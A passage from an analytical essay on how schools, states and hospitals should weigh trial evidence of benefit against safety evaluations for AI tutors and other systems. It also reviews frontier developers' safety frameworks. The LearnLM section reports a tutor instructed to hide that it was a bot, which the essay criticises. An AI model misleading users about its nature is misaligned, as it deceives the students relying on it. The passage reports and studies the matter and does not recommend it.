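He objects mainly to the quality of the evidence and to who produces it. A more radical critic could argue that effect sizes should not govern the decision even if every study were excellent. Williamson quotes another critic, Helen Beetham, who says that numbers make for a story "simpler than concerns about ethics". A trial can estimate an AI tutor's effect on mathematics scores, but it can't determine whether a seven-year-old should spend the morning talking to software, or how much control over lessons a school should give Google.

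If effect sizes were set aside, marketing and political pressure would shape deployment decisions instead. Critics of AI would also lose some of their best arguments. The evidence that plain GPT-4 harmed Turkish students came from a comparison of exam scores, and statisticians exposed the inflated meta-analyses that Williamson criticises. A large trial with a registered plan and an independent test does not share the faults of those meta-analyses, and worry about company research is a reason for charities and governments to pay for more trials of their own.

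Critics can still fairly reply that researchers measure what they have tests for. States test mathematics but not a child's relationship with a teacher, so the loss of that relationship can go unmeasured. A district can partly address this by first deciding which products it will not accept, whatever the test scores. New York and Florida did this when they ruled out companion chatbots. For the remaining products, claims about learning should still be supported by measurements of it.

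### A threshold for adopting

Some of the disagreement between these positions comes down to how people value gains and losses, and a simple calculation makes that visible. Suppose the invented tutor either works or does not. If it works, the district is better off by G, after paying for it. If it doesn't, the district loses L, which covers the licence and the teaching that the tutor displaced. With p as the probability that it works, buying is worthwhile on average when

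p × G > (1 − p) × L, which is the same as p > L ÷ (G + L)

If G is $700,000 and L is $500,000, the threshold is 500,000 ÷ 1,200,000, or about 42 per cent. The district does not need to think the tutor is more likely than not to work.

The district does need a reason to think the tutor is better than most. Suppose "works" means a gain of at least 0.10 SD. If gains from classroom software average 0.05 SD with a spread of 0.08, as expected earlier, about 27 per cent of products would meet that threshold. A district that knows nothing else about the tutor should not buy it at this price.

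People who value the outcomes differently will get different thresholds from the same formula. A parent who fears that children will lose the habit of thinking for themselves might put L at $5 million, which raises the threshold to 88 per cent. An official who counts job skills as well as test scores might put G at $2 million, which lowers it to 20 per cent. They could agree about the research and still disagree about the purchase, so it helps to ask both for their values for L and G.

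The same numbers show what a trial is worth. If the probability is only 20 per cent, buying the tutor for everyone loses money on average:

0.20 × $700,000 − 0.80 × $500,000 = −$260,000

Without more information, the district should decline and gain nothing. Suppose it could first run a trial that always gave the right answer. It would buy only if the tutor worked, so it would have a 20 per cent chance of gaining $700,000. That chance is worth $140,000 on average, which is the most the district should pay for any trial.

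A trial is worth most when the district's estimate of the chance that the system works is close to its threshold for deployment. At 42 per cent, a perfect trial would be worth about $290,000. At 5 per cent it would be worth $35,000, because it would almost certainly show that the system doesn't work, and at 95 per cent it would be worth only $25,000.

### Delay and imperfect trials

Real trials make mistakes and take time. Suppose a trial approves 80 per cent of tutors that work and 10 per cent of those that don't. (Chance alone would approve only about 2.5 per cent of useless ones. The rest allows for missing students and other flaws.) At a 20 per cent starting probability, this trial is worth

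0.20 × 0.80 × $700,000 − 0.80 × 0.10 × $500,000 = $72,000

Suppose also that the district would use the tutor for four years before replacing it, that the gains and losses build up evenly, and that the trial takes one of the four years. Then only three-quarters of the value, or $54,000, is left. That would pay for only a limited trial, but 20 districts in the same position could together justify spending over $1 million, which is a good argument for letting a state or charity pay.

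The district has another option, which is to give the tutor to a randomly chosen half of its students for the first year, then extend it to everyone or cancel. This table compares the average results over four years, before the cost of running a trial:

| Probability that the tutor works | Buy for everyone, no trial | Wait a year for someone else's trial | Give it to half by lottery, then decide |
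|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$260,000 | $54,000 | $21,500 |
| 50% | $100,000 | $191,000 | $204,000 |
| 80% | $460,000 | $329,000 | $386,000 |

At 20 per cent, the district should wait for others to try the system first. It should buy at 80 per cent, because a year's delay would then cost more than the trial would save. In between, the lottery is slightly better than waiting, but its advantage at 50 per cent is only about $12,500, which the cost of running it could easily cancel out.

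Often nobody else is running a trial, so waiting produces no evidence. In that case, releasing the product by lottery and measuring the results is the best option when the probability is between about 16 and about 68 per cent, a range that includes the 27 per cent appropriate for a typical product. This holds only if there is a comparison group and the district can cancel after the first year.

The district's size is also a problem. With 4,000 students in 160 classes, it would have only about a 55 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.10 SD, even after adjusting for earlier scores. Two districts of that size would have to work together to reach 80 per cent.

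### How much proof each use needs

The threshold rises with the loss, so the required proof should rise too. The following table uses illustrative dollar figures, with G fixed at $700,000 and L varying.

| Use | Loss if it fails | Probability needed | Proof before wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional, low-stakes tool, such as a homework helper or a drafting aid | $60,000 | 8% | Safety checks, a plausible reason to expect a benefit, and a pilot in which people actually use it |
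| Tool that replaces teaching or professional time, such as AI remedial sessions | $500,000 | 42% | One independent study, preferably randomised, that compares it with what it would replace. If there is none, a first-year lottery |
| Tool for vulnerable users or consequential decisions, such as a therapy chatbot or software that sets final grades | $2 million | 74% | Two independent studies, at least one randomised, with people like the intended users. Separate results for those most at risk, and a person who can overrule the software |

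The number of studies follows from how far each one should move the buyer. Starting from 27 per cent, a pass in the imperfect trial described above raises the probability that the tutor works to

(0.27 × 0.80) ÷ (0.27 × 0.80 + 0.73 × 0.10) ≈ 75 per cent

That probability is well above the threshold for a tool that replaces teaching, but barely enough for the highest-stakes uses. Passing a second trial with unrelated flaws would raise it to about 96 per cent. A company's own trial might be much weaker evidence. If selective reporting let 40 per cent of useless tutors pass, a pass would raise the probability only to about 43 per cent.

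The low standard of proof for optional tools is safe only if people use the tools. Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* describes two randomised trials in which 40 to 47 per cent of students never opened the AI platform and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. If only one student in twenty uses a tool enough to benefit, G falls from $700,000 to $35,000 and the threshold rises from 8 to 63 per cent. A cheap licence for everyone can then be a worse investment than an expensive timetabled program.

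New York City's public schools already treat some staff uses of AI as high-stakes. Teachers may use it to plan lessons but not to grade, manage crises or make decisions about students (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*). A hospital could similarly distinguish between software that drafts appointment letters and software that recommends treatment. The distinction should depend on what happens to a person when the software is wrong, regardless of what the product is called.

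### Contract terms

A contract can reduce the loss from a bad purchase, and with it the proof a district needs beforehand. Suppose $300,000 of the $500,000 loss is the licence and the rest is displaced teaching. If the company agrees to charge nothing when the tutor fails, L falls to $200,000 and the threshold drops from 42 to 22 per cent. A district that gives the tutor a 27 per cent chance could now buy it. But the company will want compensation for taking the risk. If it charges $500,000 for a success instead of $300,000, G falls to $500,000 and the threshold rises to 29 per cent.

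Bronson suggests contracts of this kind, in which payment depends on outcomes, but whether they work depends on the details. Payment should be based on the difference in scores between everyone offered the tutor and a comparison group, on a test that the company did not write. A company should not earn a bonus just because students' scores rose by ten points over the year, since non-users in the invented district gained 12. Even with such a comparison, a useless tutor in a district of this size would appear to raise scores by 0.05 SD or more about 15 per cent of the time, by chance. A payment that rises gradually with the measured gain is fairer to both sides than a large bonus at a single cut-off, and pooling results from several districts is fairer still.

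When nobody can measure learning in time, the district can at least avoid paying for accounts that nobody uses. In a Florida district that Bronson describes, only 56 per cent of eligible students had logged even one session with an AI mathematics tool. The contract could set a fee for each student who uses the product in a given month and name the person responsible for checking use. It should not tie payment to minutes of use, because a company can increase them without teaching anything.

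The district should also be able to match logs of each student's use with that student's scores, under a privacy agreement that both sides sign before term starts. Florida requires AI tools to keep records of student interactions for at least 30 days. That may be long enough for a worried parent, but records from September could be gone by a test in May. The contract should therefore require the company to keep the records until the evaluation ends and then delete them.

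Florida also requires companies to disclose their products' known limitations and any available independent evaluations. A district should go further and ask for a list of every trial the company has started, including unpublished ones. The district should also keep the right to publish its own results without the company's approval. The contract should include the dated log of product changes that a trial needs.

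Finally, the district must be able to leave the contract. TechSpot's *School district makes dramatic U-turn on AI* (2026) reports that Frederick County's school board voted 6–1 to restrict AI in every grade, only weeks after rolling out Gemini. A multi-year contract would make such a reversal expensive, and it would remove most of the value of a first-year lottery, which is that the district can act on the result. The contract should therefore expire on a fixed date, after the test results arrive, unless the district renews it. It should also let the district cancel early without a penalty if the company replaces the product with a substantially different one or refuses to hand over the data.

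A small district may not be able to get such terms from a company the size of Google. A state that adopts a tool for its schools, as Utah did with Gemini, is in a much better position to ask, and it has enough schools to run the lottery.

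## Weighing evidence of benefit against safety evaluations

The adoption threshold expressed everything that could go wrong with a tutor as one dollar figure, L. This works for a wasted licence or a term of weaker lessons, but less well for the chance that the tutor gives a dangerous reply to a suicidal student, which might happen to nobody in a trial and to several students a year across a state. Safety evaluations test for rare or severe failures like this, mostly before release, whereas benefit studies measure the average change in users.

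Evidence of benefit and evidence of safety cannot substitute for each other. An AI tutor could raise test scores by 0.10 standard deviations and still give one student in 50,000 a dangerous reply. Khan's claim that Khanmigo did "no harm" relied on checks that could not detect whether students learned less. A company that offered higher test scores as proof of safety would make the opposite mistake.

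The people at risk can also differ from the people who benefit. If someone uses an AI tutor's underlying model to commit fraud, the victims may never have used the tutor, so a trial of students would not include them.

### Google and Eedi's trial of LearnLM

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025) tried to show both safety and benefit. They reported on the UK trial in which human tutors checked messages drafted by Google's LearnLM model. The trial lasted seven weeks and included 165 students aged 13 to 15. When they made a mistake, 91 of the students got only pre-written hints, and the other 74 got a live chat. A random draw before each chat determined whether a human tutor worked alone or supervised LearnLM.

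LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. The tutors approved 76.4 per cent of them unchanged or with one or two characters changed, usually to remove an emoji. A review after the trial found no harmful drafts and five with errors. One gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and another contained a stray word in Chinese characters.

The paper gives the error rate as 0.1 per cent, or five out of all 3,617 drafts. But the reviewers looked for errors only among the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten, so they would have missed any error in a draft that a tutor approved unchanged. The tutors were qualified teachers and probably caught most errors. Still, most of them said LearnLM's most useful feature was that it let them support several students at once, and people handling several chats at once sometimes miss errors.

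A tutor read every message LearnLM drafted before a student saw it, so the trial is decent evidence that LearnLM is safe under this supervision, but weaker evidence that it is safe alone. When a tutor rewrote a poor draft, LearnLM's next draft responded to the corrected conversation, so the trial did not show how badly an unsupervised conversation could go.

The claim about effectiveness also applies only to LearnLM with a supervisor. After supervised chats with LearnLM, students got the first question on the next topic right 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 60.7 per cent after chats with a human alone. The interval around the 5.5-point difference runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so the two may have been equally good. The tutors' most common reason for editing a draft was pacing, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the student had found the answer. One tutor recalled that students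 "quite often" got frustrated and lost interest. Without the edits, more students might have given up. No student used LearnLM unsupervised, so the trial can't show how much the edits mattered.

A school can use both findings if it buys the supervised service, but should not rely on either if it buys a similar tutor without the supervisors. Even for the supervised service, it should make some allowance for the developer effect, because Google and Eedi tested their own product.

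### The rule of three

A record of no serious harm is only as reassuring as the number of people it covers. Suppose each user has a probability p of coming to serious harm. The chance that n users all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time comes from setting this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the statistical rule of three, if no one in a trial comes to serious harm, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is about 3 divided by the number of users. For a trial of 2,000 users, the rate could therefore still be as high as 150 in 100,000. At that rate, about 160 of the 105,000 students to whom Miami-Dade gave Gemini would come to serious harm. The true rate is probably much lower, but a trial of that size can't establish this.

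None of LearnLM's 3,617 drafted messages was harmful, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,200 drafts. Drafts for the same student resemble one another, and schools care about how many students are affected. With only 74 students, the share for whom LearnLM would draft a harmful message could be as high as about 4 per cent.

The rule also covers only harms that someone would notice and could trace to the product. Many serious harms happen to students even without the product, so researchers need a comparison group to detect an increase. Suppose 1 student in 1,000 needs emergency mental health care during a school year, and a tutor doubles that rate. A trial would need about 23,500 students in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With the same kind of random assignment, about 1,570 in each group are enough to detect a gain of 0.10 SD in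 test scores. A trial large enough to provide good evidence of a benefit could therefore miss a doubling of a serious harm.

Safety evaluators avoid this problem by testing dangerous situations directly. Suppose one student in 100 sends the tutor a message about self-harm during the year. If evaluators send 3,000 such messages and get no dangerous replies, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. At most about 1 student in 100,000 would then get a dangerous reply, a limit 150 times lower than the one from the trial with 2,000 users.

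This works only if the test messages resemble what students write. A student who mentions self-harm in slang, a few words at a time, after half an hour of fractions may get a different reply from the one the evaluators saw. Evaluators can also test only for dangers they have thought of, whereas a trial or a usage log can reveal problems that nobody expected.

### When benchmarks overstate a danger

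Bean and colleagues found that language models' medical knowledge mostly did not reach the people using them. The same gap can make a model look more dangerous than it is. AI developers worry that their models could help untrained people make biological weapons, partly because leading models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory.

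One study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some safety filters switched off. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

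The trial does not show that the models were harmless. So few people finished that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and the models they tested date from mid-2025.

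This trial has the same design as a benefit study, except that success at the task is the harm, so its results should be read by the same rules. The interval is too wide to support an AI developer's claim of safety, just as it would be too wide to support a tutoring company's claim of benefit. Developers also had an interest in the result. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several of them founded, although the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

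The written tests are still a useful early warning for a developer deciding on safeguards. If they overstate the danger, the developer takes some unnecessary precautions, whereas a hospital that relies on inflated diagnostic scores may give patients worse care.

### Whether harm and benefit deserve the same standard of proof

That difference in costs is one of four reasons to require less proof of harm before acting than proof of benefit before buying.

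Some harms, such as a death, are irreversible, whereas a school district can cancel a useless AI tutor and help the students catch up. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced AI models, lists features to consider when identifying large-scale risks, including difficulty of reversal and the possibility that a few people could cause disproportionate damage. It also invokes the precautionary principle where the data do not yet allow a full assessment.

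An AI system can also harm people who never used it. A student with an AI tutor gets its benefits along with its risks, but students' higher mathematics scores do not compensate the victim of a weapon or fraud that AI helped produce.

The people who decide to sell or adopt an AI system are often not the ones harmed by its mistakes. When a school district buys one, for example, the company earns the licence fee and the superintendent gets credit for better scores, but a student bears the consequences of a dangerous reply. Even if the company and the superintendent are honest, they will tend to give that risk too little weight. A stricter standard for safety partly corrects for this.

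The case against different standards is that forgoing a benefit also causes harm. If a hospital waits for more safety data before using an AI system, a patient could die of a cancer that a doctor missed and the system would have caught. That death is as irreversible as one caused by the system's misdiagnosis, and the patient did not choose the delay. The harm from delay is only harder to see, as critics of the 1962 drug law also complained.

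A school that refuses a product does not remove the risk, because its students still have chatbots at home. A safety claim therefore needs a comparison condition as much as a benefit claim does. Nobody can prove that a harm will not happen. If a study observes no cases of a harm among n users, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its rate at about 3/n, which shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero.

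These objections are strongest when the benefit and the harm are of the same kind. A hospital should compare lives saved with lives lost, and count a death from delay as much as a death from error. The objections are much weaker for a mathematics tutor, where the benefit is a modest gain in scores and the worst harm is a student's death. The stricter standard should apply when a harm is severe, irreversible or imposed on others. A school district can weigh a lesser harm, such as a dull lesson, against the benefit of better lessons without applying that standard.

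Even a deployer that generally holds evidence of benefit and evidence of harm to the same standard should not use the usual 5 per cent test to decide whether to investigate a severe harm. Suppose a trial of an AI tutor has 2,000 students in each group, and three students in the tutor group attempt suicide while none in the other group do. If the tutor had no effect, all three would still be in the tutor group by chance one time in eight. The result is not statistically significant, but a school district would be reckless to do nothing for that reason. It should read the three students' conversations with the tutor immediately, and probably suspend the tutor until it has.

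### Three procedures

A deployer can combine the two kinds of evidence by setting a limit on serious harm and rejecting any product that exceeds it, however large the benefit. The deployer then weighs the benefits of the remaining products against their drawbacks. The main advantage of this approach is that a company can't use impressive trial results to excuse a safety problem. The main disadvantage is that it ignores what people lose when a useful product is rejected for narrowly exceeding the limit.

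Drug regulators weigh benefits and harms together. They may approve a cancer drug with side effects they would not accept in a hay fever tablet, because cancer is more serious. This approach uses all the evidence, but it requires someone to compare very different outcomes. Regulators have expert staff and data from controlled trials, and they keep monitoring for rare side effects after approval because the trials are too small to detect them. A school district buying an AI system has few of these resources and may be relying on the seller's estimate of the benefit.

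A third approach sets several limits in advance and allows more risk where the expected benefit is larger. A health service might tolerate one serious error in 100,000 uses of an app that gives general advice, and ten errors in the same number of uses of an app that detects strokes. This requires the same value judgments as joint weighing, but people make them before considering a particular product, when no contract is at stake. A company will still have a reason to exaggerate the benefit if doing so moves its product into a more lenient class.

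### Whether developers' frameworks let benefit count

Large AI developers have their own procedures for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. These procedures focus mainly on catastrophes such as attacks with biological weapons or a loss of human control over AI.

A developer that signs the EU code agrees to release a model only if its large-scale risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. It also agrees to explain to regulators why the risks are acceptable. The rules for this decision do not mention benefits. Developers choose their own risk limits, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they must define them in advance and can't loosen them just before a release. A developer that expects its models to do great good could still choose looser ones from the start. The code also encourages safeguards that preserve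 useful abilities, for example by blocking help with biological weapons without blocking medical research.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months that explains whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. Before version 3 took effect in February 2026, the policy committed the company to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions.

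The policy again works something like a gate in one situation, when Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The company will then require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and will delay release if necessary.

The policy describes the evidence on risks in some detail, but requires only an explanation of the benefits to the world as a whole. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision, although the board and the company's trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on what rivals are doing. A company that weighs its own product's benefits against risks to other people has a reason to be optimistic about the benefits, so its claims about them deserve at least as much scrutiny as a tutoring company's marketing claims.

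OpenAI and Google DeepMind state their conditions for release in terms of risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* holds back models with "High" capabilities in dangerous areas until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the associated risks. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders on whether a model is safe enough. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also addresses severe risks. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a model with critical capabilities needs a safety case, which is an argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. A governance body must approve the safety case before general release.

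These are formal requirements, but people inside the companies decide what is "sufficient" or "acceptable", and they may be easier to satisfy when they expect a model to be very useful. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises that framework for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. Companies can also change the requirements. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that the company was preparing a new version of its framework.

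These frameworks are all used to evaluate models, and for a school that matters more than their details. Even a framework that accounted for benefits perfectly would not show whether a tutor built on the model helps students learn fractions.

### Safety standards for schools

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), updated in January, sets safety standards for AI products in England's schools. The standards cover 13 areas, from filtering harmful content to mental health. Suppliers should not exaggerate what their tools can do and should support any claims with "robust and transparent evidence". The standards do not define that phrase or require a trial that measures learning. Their closest provision is that developers should publish a plan for how a product will affect children's development, including the outcomes they will measure.

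The standards treat some losses of learning as safety problems. By default, products should start with hints, show a full solution only after a genuine attempt, and report to teachers how often students rely on the system to think for them. The Turkish trial supports this approach, but the newer experiment with American college students does not, because immediate answers worked better than hints. A rule about hints could therefore exclude a tutor that teaches well. When the concern is that students will learn less, a benefit study also tests safety, and its result should outweigh an assumption about design.

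The UK trial of LearnLM shows a different kind of problem that the standards can identify. The model's instructions told it not to let students know it was a bot, and included a stock reply reminding rude students that they were "speaking to a real person". The students had agreed to take part knowing that tutors might use AI, and a real person approved each message, so the reply was partly true, but it would be false without that person. The updated standards expect products not to imply personhood or mislead users. A reviewer who checked each message for harmful content could easily miss the problem, because it concerns what the student believes about the whole conversation.

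It is unclear how many products meet the new safety expectations. Davies (2026) suspected in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many tools in schools did not yet do so. The EDDS Institute, which audits educational technology, told Parliament that assurance based on documents does not test whether systems operate safely in real conditions. 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked* criticises the government for refusing to make standards for classroom technology enforceable.

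The Department for Education has since opened a consultation on certifying the safety of such products. In an answer to Parliament in April, a minister called safety the top priority but also said that decisions about pupils' use of AI should involve "evaluating the benefits and risks" (Parallel Parliament, *Primary Education*, 2026). A safety certificate would help, provided that schools did not mistake it for proof that a product works. It would cover only the risks, so schools would still need evidence of the benefits.

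Microsoft's pledges to American schools have the same gap. Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* describes a guide for parents that the company published on 2 December 2026. The binding commitments behind it date from September, when Microsoft accepted ten principles written by the American Federation of Teachers, a large teachers' union. Districts can add these principles to their contracts. Among other things, they ban training AI models on student or teacher data, ban chatbots designed to foster emotional attachment, require notice of data breaches within 72 hours, and let districts end the contract and seek damages if Microsoft breaks the terms. Anthropic has also adopted the principles.

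These terms are useful, and a district should probably accept them, but none of the principles Keierleber describes requires evidence that students learn. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for the city's moratorium, called the standards "a giant nothingburger" that did not adequately address the effects on learning and well-being. Her criticism is fair about learning but too harsh on the privacy terms, which a district can enforce. The head of Microsoft's work with schools told Keierleber that AI must not be allowed to harm children's learning or well-being. Microsoft could back this with a contract that includes a comparison group, an independent test and a refund if scores fall.

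### One deployment under all three procedures

Suppose a state is considering the invented tutor for 100,000 students. An independent trial found a gain of 0.10 SD, which officials value at $15 million a year after costs, or $150 per student. Evaluators also sent the tutor 1,000 messages about self-harm and received two dangerous replies. If one student in 100 sends such a message each year, about two students a year would get a dangerous reply. Because this estimate is based on only two failures, the true number could be as high as about six.

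Under a gate, the state might allow at most one dangerous reply a year per 100,000 students, and apply that limit to the upper figure. The tutor fails, and would fail even if it raised scores by 0.50 SD. The company then changes the tutor so that any message about self-harm brings in a trained member of staff. Evaluators send 3,000 new messages and get no dangerous replies, which lowers the upper figure to one. The tutor now passes, and the state can consider the benefit.

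Under joint weighing, officials have to put a price on a dangerous reply. Suppose they choose $2 million, because most would lead to no injury but a few could be fatal. The expected harm is then $4 million a year, or $12 million at the upper figure. Both are less than the annual benefit of $15 million, so the state launches the tutor at once. Officials would also object to waiting for the repair, because a three-month delay would lose $3.75 million worth of learning to avoid an average of about half a dangerous reply, or $1 million in expected harm.

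If limits vary with benefit, the state might have decided beforehand to allow one dangerous reply per 100,000 students for most tools, and five for tools with an independently measured gain of at least 0.10 SD. The tutor qualifies for the higher limit but does not yet meet it, because its upper figure is six. Suppose evaluators send 3,000 more messages and get six more dangerous replies. The failure rate stays the same, but the larger sample lowers the upper figure to 3.6. The tutor can now be approved even though nobody has fixed it, so the state should still insist on the repair.

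Joint weighing gives the fastest answer but is the easiest to manipulate. At these prices, the state would tolerate up to 7.5 dangerous replies a year. If the gain came from a company study that overstated it by a factor of 1.7, the state would tolerate almost 13. A parent might also refuse to put any price on a dangerous reply to a child, and officials would have trouble justifying the $2 million figure.

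The gate is the best choice for this tutor because the repair is quick, the harm could be irreversible, and students can later make up the roughly $38 worth of learning each would lose by waiting. But the gate should cover only severe harms. If the tutor bores some students or weakens their algebra while improving their fractions, the state should count that against the gain in the same trial.

The answer could be different for a hospital. Suppose a diagnostic assistant would prevent 40 deaths a year among 100,000 patients and cause two, and nobody knows how to prevent those two. A safety rule that allowed only one death would block the assistant, and 38 more patients would die each year than if the hospital used it. The hospital should weigh the deaths prevented against the deaths caused, as a drug regulator would, and keep looking for a way to prevent the two. But it would need very good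 evidence that the assistant would prevent 40 deaths, from a trial with real patients and doctors.
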